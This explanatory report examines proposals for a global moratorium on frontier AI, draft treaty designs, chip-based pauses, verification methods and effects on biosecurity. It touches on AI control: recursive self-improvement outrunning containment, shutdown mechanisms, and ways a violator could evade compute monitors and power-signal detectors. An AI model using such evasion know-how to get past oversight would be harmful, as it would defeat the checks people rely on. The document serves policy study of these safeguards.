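# Is a global moratorium on frontier AI realistic, and what does its absence mean for biotechnology and biosafety?

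## What is a moratorium on frontier AI, and who wants one?

A moratorium on frontier AI would be a binding halt to work on the most capable general-purpose AI models, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves. In March 2023 the frontier was GPT-4, from the US company OpenAI, which today's leading systems far surpass. Campaigners, scientists and some lawmakers have called for some form of halt since that month. As of December 2026, no government has imposed one and no treaty requires one.

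### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them, a company collects an enormous amount of text, images and computer code and runs it through the network in data centres full of specialised chips. At each step, the network predicts the next fragment of text, and software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months.

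Further training then makes the raw predictor useful. People and automated graders score its answers, and engineers train it on mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. Even a finished model performs better with more computing time per question or with access to tools such as a web browser.

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of text fragments, then by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion text fragments would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone who knows a company's plans can estimate training compute before the run begins, which is a large part of its appeal to regulators.

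The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, gave two more reasons for targeting training in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Most researchers regard the compute used in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the model will be, and only a very small pool of companies can manage the largest runs. A halt to training also takes effect before there is a model to copy. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, it cannot recall the copies.

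A rule that caps the size of training runs does little about advances made after pre-training or alongside it, such as better algorithms that get more capability out of a smaller run.

### Four proposals that people confuse

| Proposal | What it stops | What it leaves running | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed pause | New training runs above some level of capability or compute | Products already on sale, smaller models, most AI research | On a fixed date, unless someone extends it |
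| Conditional moratorium | A defined activity, such as training or selling frontier models | Whatever falls outside the definition | When stated conditions hold, which may be never |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Work to build AI that greatly exceeds human ability in most domains | Today's models and any successors short of that line | No planned end |
| Pacing | Nothing outright; it lengthens the time between advances | All development, at a lower speed | When the companies or governments involved decide |

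Proposals often combine these. For example, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The terms have also become more confusing because the Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence," a term campaigners use much more narrowly.

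Pacing is the proposal that AI companies themselves have taken up. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier", and The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* reported public support from the heads of OpenAI and xAI. The practical steps so far are fairly modest. On November 30 Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable ones. This waiting period is a first limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Neither measure binds any other company, and Anthropic can drop both at any time.

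### The calls for a halt, 2023 to 2026

The first call for a pause to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though existing products would have stayed on the market. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, while policymakers built up regulators, liability law and a system for tracking large pools of computing power.

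The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who advised on the drafting, signed the letter. So did Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It had 27,565 signatures by early May, and the Future of Life Institute's website later showed 31,810, though the institute admitted that pranksters had added some false names in the first days.

The letter had no visible effect on training. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead" six months later. Musk told a conference in France that he had never expected anyone to agree and had wanted to put his view on record (Fortune, 2023). The laboratories' decision to carry on is understandable, because the letter contained no compute threshold and no method for checking compliance. A company that stopped would have had to trust its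 rivals to stop too. The institute conceded in its FAQs that the governance work it wanted would take longer than six months.

The debate did change. Axios credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, and linked it to the voluntary safety commitments that the White House then obtained from technology companies. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought its authors had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. By September Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the letter, was talking about "slowing down" AI development and pinning his hopes on a British summit.

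The institute's next major attempt, a statement released on October 22, 2025, dropped both the deadline and the reference to a particular model. More than 800 public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The coalition was politically much broader than in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton alongside Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement has since gathered more than 134,000 signatures.

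This proposal seems to have no agreed name. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) used "halt", "pause" and "moratorium" for it within a few lines. Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. It is a conditional moratorium, because the prohibition would end once two conditions are met, but the signatories did not name anyone to judge whether the conditions are met.

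A more serious difficulty is that the prohibition covers a result, whereas the 2023 pause covered an activity. An inspector can measure a training run, but enforcing a prohibition on superintelligence requires predicting which run, or which series of later improvements, would produce it. Even the definition is a little loose. Hardin describes AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the wording in the statement's preamble is "essentially all", as reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

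In a US poll that the institute published with the statement, 64% of respondents said that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. These figures come from a campaigner, so they deserve some caution. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited them to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure that appears to count everyone who did not endorse the status quo, including the undecided.

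In Britain, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, has taken up the cause in Parliament. On January 29, 2026, he asked the government in the House of Lords what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that leadership in developing and deploying AI was the way to "keep us safest of all", according to the Church Times.

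Hunt made the case at greater length in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published in February as officials gathered in New Delhi for an AI summit. Hunt argues that companies will not stop by themselves because each feels compelled to keep up with the others. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is cited as evidence because he said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Hunt thinks governments must break the deadlock, and offers as precedents a nuclear arms treaty from the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's nations have ratified. Hunt also considers Britain well placed to lead because it wrote rules for in vitro fertilisation early and has helped to negotiate several arms treaties. The precedents show that rivals can sign agreements in bad times, but they are weaker evidence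 that anyone could verify compliance with a moratorium, a problem Hunt does not address.

The widest demand so far came on September 29, 2026, at the end of a month in which an Anthropic researcher had resigned in public over fears of losing control of AI. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the scale of the coalition, whose members work on matters from labour rights to environmental justice. They want an immediate global halt to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI, and they want investors to stop financing it. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) carries the text, with five conditions for lifting the halt:

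- independent certification of advanced models before release, including proof of effective containment and shutdown mechanisms;
- disclosure of companies' spending on safety, their failed tests and their serious incidents;
- a duty to find and prevent human rights and environmental harms, backed by civil and criminal liability for executives;
- prohibition of capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as recursive self-improvement that could outrun containment;
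- strict controls on AI in critical sectors, among them health and finance.

The coalition's proposal goes well beyond the earlier calls. The 2023 letter would have left existing products on sale, whereas a halt to deployment and sale would also cover finished models. The coalition defines frontier AI by its potential to cause "severe or widespread harm", without reference to size or compute, so regulators would have to decide which models count before they could halt any. Several of the conditions also amount to a full programme of corporate regulation, so even a model that passed every safety test would have to wait until governments had legislated on executive liability.

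Some politicians support a moratorium, but not many. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The leaders of Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries issued a joint declaration on frontier AI in September 2026, but The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted that they asked for standards, verification and perhaps a new international institution, not a slowdown.

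### The main arguments

The main argument for a halt is that safety research needs more time. Developers do not yet know how to control AI much more capable than people, capabilities are improving faster than the methods of control, and a mistake with such a system might be impossible to undo. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. That is a personal judgement that no measurement could confirm, but a far smaller chance would still justify delay if the delay made AI substantially safer. The halt would have to be collective because a company that slows down alone mostly loses its place to a rival. Many supporters also argue that a few private companies have no right to set the level of danger for everyone else, which would hold even if the technical risk turned out to be small. The civil society groups also point to present harms such as mass fraud and surveillance.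 However, a halt would only postpone the control problem if safety research made no progress in the meantime.

Opponents doubt that a halt would work and think it would do harm. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the 2023 letter, summarises their case well. A halt would delay benefits in drug development, diagnosis and education. No US agency had clear legal authority to order one, and companies would immediately challenge it in court. Cheating would be hard to detect, because data and computing power, unlike uranium, are easy to obtain and have many legitimate uses. Regulators would struggle to write rules that developers could not evade, and disputes would break out over what should follow as the end date approached. Other countries would meanwhile continue their own development. Brookings was considering a purely American moratorium,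 and this last objection mostly doesn't apply to a global one. Cheating would be even harder to detect under a global halt, however, since governments would have to find violations in each other's data centres as well as at home. Much of the disagreement is therefore about verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply.

### Biological risk and two kinds of model

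Biology came into this debate early. In its 2023 FAQs, the Future of Life Institute cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers showed that a model built to generate medicines could instead generate designs for new biochemical weapons. This is dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also be used to cause harm. For example, learning which mutations let an animal virus spread between people helps vaccine designers, but it might also help an attacker.

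Biosafety means preventing accidental infection or release from laboratories, with measures such as sealed cabinets, filtered air and protective clothing. Biosecurity means preventing the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological agents, including by laboratory staff, and relies more on locked freezers, staff vetting and checks on who orders what.

The AI involved also comes in two kinds. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a general-purpose model, trained largely on human language and code. It can explain a method, summarise the literature or help work out why an experiment failed, in plain words for people with little training. A biological AI model learns from data such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. Its output is typically a sequence, a structure or a score, which is of little use to someone who cannot interpret it and has no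 laboratory to make the molecule. A chatbot with access to the right software can operate a biological model for its user.

Most biological AI models need far less training compute than a frontier chatbot, so a halt to the largest training runs would leave nearly all of them unaffected. The backers of the 2025 statement want specialised AI tools for health to continue.

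## How would a global moratorium work?

Two groups of researchers have drawn up fairly detailed plans for a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, drafted a treaty with numbered articles, definitions and limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. More than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published the other plan, the "hardwired pause", in October 2026. It would act mainly on the chips. Both plans would stop the training of new frontier models but allow inference (running existing models), so someone who uses a chatbot at work would notice little on the first day.

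### The draft agreement

The central rule would be a cap on training compute. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal everywhere. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need no permission. Models that predate the agreement would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training. Many of these are open-weight models that nobody can withdraw, but governments could still prevent large modifications.

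The draft measures computing capacity in H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Scher and colleagues calculated how long 16 of these chips would need to reach the lowest and highest limits. The other times below are scaled from their figures to larger numbers of chips and don't account for the difficulty of coordinating them.

| Training compute | What the draft forbids above this level | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
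|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Training without inspectors' approval | About a week | Under two minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Further training of models that predate the agreement | About ten weeks | About 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | All training, unless the agreement's technical body grants an exemption | Two years | Under three hours |

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap low. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would need 120 times that much compute. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also wanted to leave a margin for better training methods.

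Enforcing the cap depends on knowing where the chips are. Any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and network connections, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

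The draft also restricts research on training general-purpose models better, spreading training across scattered sites, making AI chips, and designing faster or more efficient ones. An international technical body would classify this work as either controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Each government would set penalties for its own researchers. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis could continue. There is some precedent in US law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons as restricted by default, even when a private citizen produces it. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research and acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to track researchers, but they think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

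The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them from its members, which would be both a penalty and a reason to join. Enforcement would start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the violator's project, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage or military force. Gathering chips in known buildings would make them easier to disable.

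Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not ready to sign the full agreement. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding obligations over time. Chip registration could also happen in steps, with sites that have more than 100,000 H100s declared in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. However, a slower schedule would give governments more time to hide chips.

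The halt has no end date and could last for decades. The suggested conditions for lifting it are a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in AI control, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong safeguards against misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Leaders could add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. None of these conditions has a numerical test. Council decisions require consensus, so either the United States or China could presumably keep the restrictions in place, although a country could withdraw.

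### The hardwired pause

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday propose that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. They describe this in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper article on the report they helped write.

Inference only runs data forward through the network, while training must also adjust the parameters, so a chip designer can leave out or restrict what that adjustment requires. The most extreme version fixes one model permanently in the hardware. The chip company Taalas already does this by storing a model's parameters in read-only memory, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026). Few customers want a chip tied to a model that will soon be out of date, but a pause on new models would largely remove that objection.

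The plan relies on a supply chain with very few suppliers at several stages. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Each machine ships in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to the three researchers' article in Mint, and its mirrors come from one German firm, Zeiss. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the work of packaging them with memory, while only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A few governments could therefore cut off the supply of new training chips. Taiwan's disputed status complicates any treaty, but Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States, which Scher and colleagues suggest copying.

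China is the main exception. It makes some notable AI chips and can build the second-best type of lithography machine, though Fithian says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that it needs other components from abroad. The plan assumes that both China and the United States want a pause if each can confirm that the other has stopped.

A production halt would not affect the training chips already in data centres. Governments would first have to register the vast majority of these chips, using sales and tax records, and then check that owners were not using them to train AI. One option is to connect the chips with slow network cables, because large training runs need much faster links than inference does. Owners would phase out the old chips only once factories were producing enough inference-only chips, because scrapping the old ones sooner would cut off the AI services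 that the plan is supposed to preserve.

Such a pause could arguably last ten years or more, because a violation would have to be very large to matter. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. An evader trying to go well beyond Astra would need even more chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that it was using them for something else, such as serving paying customers. The chips would also be ageing, because AI chips typically last only a few years and nobody would be making replacements.

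Halting production also limits the growth of compute, whereas the draft agreement lets factories keep making monitored AI chips and leaves any cap on output to the council. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two powers and finds that growing compute shortens the time one has to respond to a secret advance by the other, even when both are complying. A large stock of idle chips could also lead to a sudden burst of development when the pause ends. A hardwired pause should leave less training hardware for such a burst, since owners would have retired much of it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) illustrates why timing matters with a scenario in which a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 to a laboratory's accumulated risk during the pause and saves 0.20 afterwards. The same pause raises total risk if it begins after about month 13. These figures depend on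 the model's assumptions.

### A data centre's first year

Suppose an American company owns a data centre with 100,000 H100s. Half train its next frontier model, and half run its current chatbot for customers.

Under the draft agreement, a company training a frontier model would have to stop the run on the day the treaty takes effect, but could keep selling its existing chatbot. It could also fine-tune the chatbot, though its whole data center could use up the compute limit for fine-tuning an older model in about 17 minutes. For any run above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would need to see all the code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. Inspectors could refuse any technique that is not on an approved list.

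During the first four months the government registers the company's chips. The company keeps its building and property, although a cluster of 40 chips at its research office might have to move to the main site, where staff could use it remotely. It can use the idle half of the data centre to serve customers if inspectors can confirm what the chips are doing; otherwise those chips must be turned off. The company may buy more chips, but every transfer requires 14 days' notice and approval, and a broken chip stays on the register until someone certifies its destruction. Researchers who were improving training methods have to work on something else. Some may be interviewed about their work, and auditors may move into the office. By the end of the year the company is selling much the same chatbot, perhaps with a few approved refinements, and has moved some of its researchers to medical or industrial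 software.

Holliday described the hardwired pause to Nautilus as a template that can take different forms, so the timing of steps in its first year is harder to predict. The company again stops its training run and keeps selling the chatbot. Any outstanding order for training chips falls through because the supplier may no longer make them. The company registers its existing chips and accepts checks or technical limits that make training difficult. It probably runs the chatbot on those chips for most of the year, since manufacturers need time to design and produce replacements. When inference-only chips arrive, it starts replacing the old ones. Researchers with a good reason to train a model could apply to a "scientific preserve", an internationally governed site where training chips would remain available for declared, transparent work.

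The pause might be quite profitable for this company because no competitor could launch a better model. The three Berkeley researchers acknowledge in Mint that existing developers could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them.

### Improvement after training

The draft agreement covers further training fairly well. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at a task, both count towards its limits. It is less clear about improvements that don't change the model's parameters, such as better tools or more computing time per question. Its definition of frontier methods excludes prompting and similar techniques, but the commentary on the research ban includes advances in inference. A company could therefore reasonably claim that a much more capable version of its old chatbot was legal.

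Inference-only chips would block ordinary fine-tuning, but they would also make long computations cheaper, so existing models could keep improving for years by computing for longer. Reinforcement learning may also provide a loophole, because generating a model's attempts at a task is inference. An evader could generate the attempts on permitted chips and update the parameters on a small hidden stock of old ones. Limiting the permitted chips to approved models would close most of this gap, since each round of learning produces a slightly different, unapproved model.

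A harder problem is that existing models can help with AI research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues saw no obvious way for the models of the time to bring superintelligence much closer, so their draft concentrates on training. That judgement now looks wrong, because Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in AI research would be pointless if such models contributed little. Holliday is right that a model cannot train its successor on inference-only chips, but it could still design a better training method for use elsewhere or after the pause. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that once models are dangerous to run, governments would have to monitor inference as well, even on small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that can do restricted research, because running one takes relatively few chips.

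### More efficient algorithms

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, which 16 unregistered chips could supply in two years. Governments could keep lowering the limits to match, but the 16-chip threshold would then fall below a single H100 within three years. They would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally unacceptable and perhaps impossible. This is their main reason for restricting research. The average rate may also understate the danger, since one invention, the transformer (the network design behind today's chatbots), produced about two years' worth of gains.

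The same trend is a serious problem for the ten-year estimate. If efficiency tripled every year for a decade, it would rise about 59,000-fold, and a training run that once needed 100,000 chips would need only two. Even a run ten times the size of Astra's would need only about 17. An Astra-sized run would still need at least 1,000 chips after ten years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 1.6 times a year. The Berkeley researchers say that the length of the pause depends on these gains. A halt would probably slow the gains, because researchers could no longer test ideas in very large runs, but nobody knows by how much. Without restrictions on research like those in the draft agreement, a decade looks optimistic.

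Cheaper training would also weaken control of the supply chain. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, nobody can secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, but this would become feasible if fewer, simpler chips were enough for training.

### Small and biological models

Under the draft agreement's lowest limit, 10²² FLOP, a developer could train a one-billion-parameter model on about 1.6 trillion letters of DNA without approval. A few biological models are much larger. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the draft's cap of 10²⁴. A successor of that size would need an exemption, which the draft allows for medical technology and other work considered safe, and either the United States or China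 could veto the exemption.

These rules are poorly suited to identifying biological danger. Because they aim to prevent superintelligence, they distinguish models by size and by whether they advance general abilities. A small model trained to design toxins could fall below every limit without anyone examining it. Both plans would also let people keep using today's chatbots, including for whatever help they can give with biology.

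The hardwired pause might be harder on legitimate biologists than on people with harmful intentions. A laboratory that trains its own small models needs chips that can train, and these would become scarce as production stopped and owners retired the old ones. Scientific preserves could meet some of the demand, and the severity of the shortage would depend largely on whether ordinary graphics cards counted as training-capable. Someone with harmful intentions would need only a few old chips to train a small model, and the Berkeley researchers admit in Mint that training on a single computer may be impossible to detect.

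## Could countries check that others had stopped?

A government that stops training frontier models needs a way to check that its rivals have stopped too. A country could cheat by keeping undeclared AI chips, training a forbidden model in a declared data centre, or continuing forbidden research, which may need only a few chips.

Nuclear inspectors already face a similar problem. Under the safeguards that *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors measure and monitor that material, and they look for secret sites using their own analysis and tips from national intelligence agencies. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to AI chips. They point out that a state that cheated would choose the route inspectors monitor least well, so excellent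 monitoring of declared data centres is little use if nobody can find the undeclared ones.

### Finding undeclared chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the options and recommends tracking chips, as the draft agreement does, rather than searching for secret buildings. Inspectors would check the chips at each declared site against a register and install cameras so that nobody could remove any between visits. None of this needs new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think a register could be running within a year.

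New chips are easier to track than older ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Millions of older chips were already in use by late 2024, with no central record of them. An inspector can confirm that the declared chips are present, but a country cannot easily prove that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial remedy. The supply of chips is finite, so each one that inspectors account for reduces the number that could be missing.

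Very large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, maps American data centres using satellite images of cooling equipment, land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. It estimates that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio has cost $18 billion to build and draws about 691 megawatts, TechSpot reported. Smaller sites are a bigger problem. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warned that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power, and that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so a 100-megawatt site could run roughly 70,000 of them. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would not rely on it. A secret state project would also be unlikely to file the public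 permits that Epoch AI uses.

Human sources could fill some of the gaps. Data centres need operators, hardware suppliers and cooling technicians as well as AI researchers, and Scher and colleagues propose interviewing all of them. They also propose that the authorities infiltrate smuggling networks by posing as buyers or sellers of chips.

Chips could eventually report their own location by exchanging signals with servers in known places. The delay would show roughly how far away each chip was. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take two to four years to develop. The hard part is making the chip resist tampering by a government that owns it and can take it apart.

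### Checking a declared data centre

A chip's location does not show what it is being used for. One of the simplest checks on use relies on the same slow network connections as the hardwired pause. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. They could check the cables without seeing any of the company's code. However, the slow links might also disrupt permitted services that handle images or video, and a new training method could make the restriction less effective.

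A more thorough approach is to account for all the work the chips do. The operator records every job, and inspectors rerun a sample to see whether the results match. If the confirmed jobs use nearly all the computing time, too little remains for a large forbidden run.

Companies and governments would not want to show a rival their code, so Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. As an AI operator's computers run, they produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that can later show whether a file has been changed without revealing its content. The operator later supplies the files to the neutral data centre, where software checks that they match the commitments, tests them against the rules and reports only the result. Both sides would have to be confident that the data centre leaked nothing.

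Some of the technology needed for such checks exists. Recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which lets several parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined used this kind of technology to protect one another's data. Harack thinks it is good enough to start checking commercial models, but would not count on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

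Sensors outside the chip could provide separate evidence. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software trained only on permitted work then flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training, and in continuous monitoring it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

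That is an impressive result for one chip running a small model. At the same rate, however, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting. The method also depends on trustworthy reference recordings of permitted work. If these are incomplete or corrupted, the software can raise constant alarms or, worse, miss training without any sign of failure.

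Power readings for a whole workload have a similar limit. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five kinds of work that did not train a model but used power in a rhythm similar to training. All three of its detection rules classified them as training in at least 97% of recordings. A suspicious reading could therefore justify an inspection but would not prove a violation.

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that countries could not yet check whether others were following rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They think devices outside the chip might take only months of focused work to build and install, but new features inside chips would take several years. In April 2026 Harack was still urging governments and companies to begin this work.

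### Finding forbidden research

Research is harder to monitor because much of it uses few chips. Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new algorithms in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The draft agreement would not require owners to declare one, because its threshold is the equivalent of 16 H100s.

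Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need a bigger test, which is easier to detect. Inspectors could also review the code for every large permitted training run and look for methods that nobody knew before the restrictions began. This would stop a secret project from using its discoveries on monitored chips, but not on hidden ones.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms, some aimed at secret projects and others at declared laboratories and chips or the spread of dangerous models and methods. Most of the ones that are ready involve people. Perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough for intelligence agencies and interviewers to focus on. Most would probably obey a criminal ban. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

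Governments could also pay informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For someone reporting on a secret state project, asylum for the whole family might matter more than money. Inspectors could work permanently inside AI companies, as US regulators have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Surprise inspections have a weaker record, since no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded one, even though the treaty lets members do so at short notice and the inspected country can't refuse.

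Declared laboratories produce too much code for human inspectors to read. An AI system could screen it and report only possible violations, but inspectors would need proof that the system had checked all the code and that nobody had manipulated its results. Any agreement would also need limits on such tools, which a government could use against legitimate research or its critics.

Most of these measures will become less useful as AI systems take over research. A project that runs on AI needs fewer people, so it has fewer potential whistleblowers, and a copied model is much harder to find than a team of scientists. For this reason, Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. An agreement would be easier to verify if it took effect while AI research still needed many people.

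The table lists the main mechanisms. The times are how long each would take to develop once serious work begins, so waiting does not shorten them.

| Mechanism | What it could help to find | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections and a chip register | Missing or relocated chips | Within a year, if countries grant access |
| Satellite images and intelligence work | Large undeclared sites, secret projects | Available now |
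| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | All three kinds of cheating | Available now, but success depends on people talking |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Large training runs in declared sites | Feasible with existing technology |
| Chips that report their location | Relocated chips | Two to four years |
| Secure monitoring devices beside existing chips | Forbidden work on declared chips | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit |
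| Repeating declared work in a neutral data centre | False records of computing work | Probably a few years |
| Automated review of code and AI use | Forbidden research in declared laboratories | Tools exist, but proving full coverage to outsiders needs development |

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Many people think an AI moratorium would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. AI chips have no distinctive physical signature and look much like other computers from a distance. A company can use the same chip to serve customers and, hours later, to train a forbidden model. Nuclear inspectors have also had decades to improve their methods.

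Inspections would also expose valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues note that this is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, since inspectors would have had to look inside the civilian biotechnology industry. Countries agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after solving the verification problem, which took decades. They also gave up chemical and biological weapons when the leading powers had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and there may be no comparable substitute for advanced AI.

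The main reply is that frontier training needs a huge number of chips, which would be hard to hide. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2% of the country's economic output, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). A rival trying to move beyond the frontier in secret would need a large share of that kind of infrastructure, along with the electricity and staff to run it.

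This is a good reply for the largest training runs, at least in the first few years of a pause. It is much weaker for other violations. A visible data centre may still be running forbidden work, and the building boom is adding many lawful sites that inspectors would have to check. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips a violator needs. Small-scale research is already harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and large-scale training could become so.

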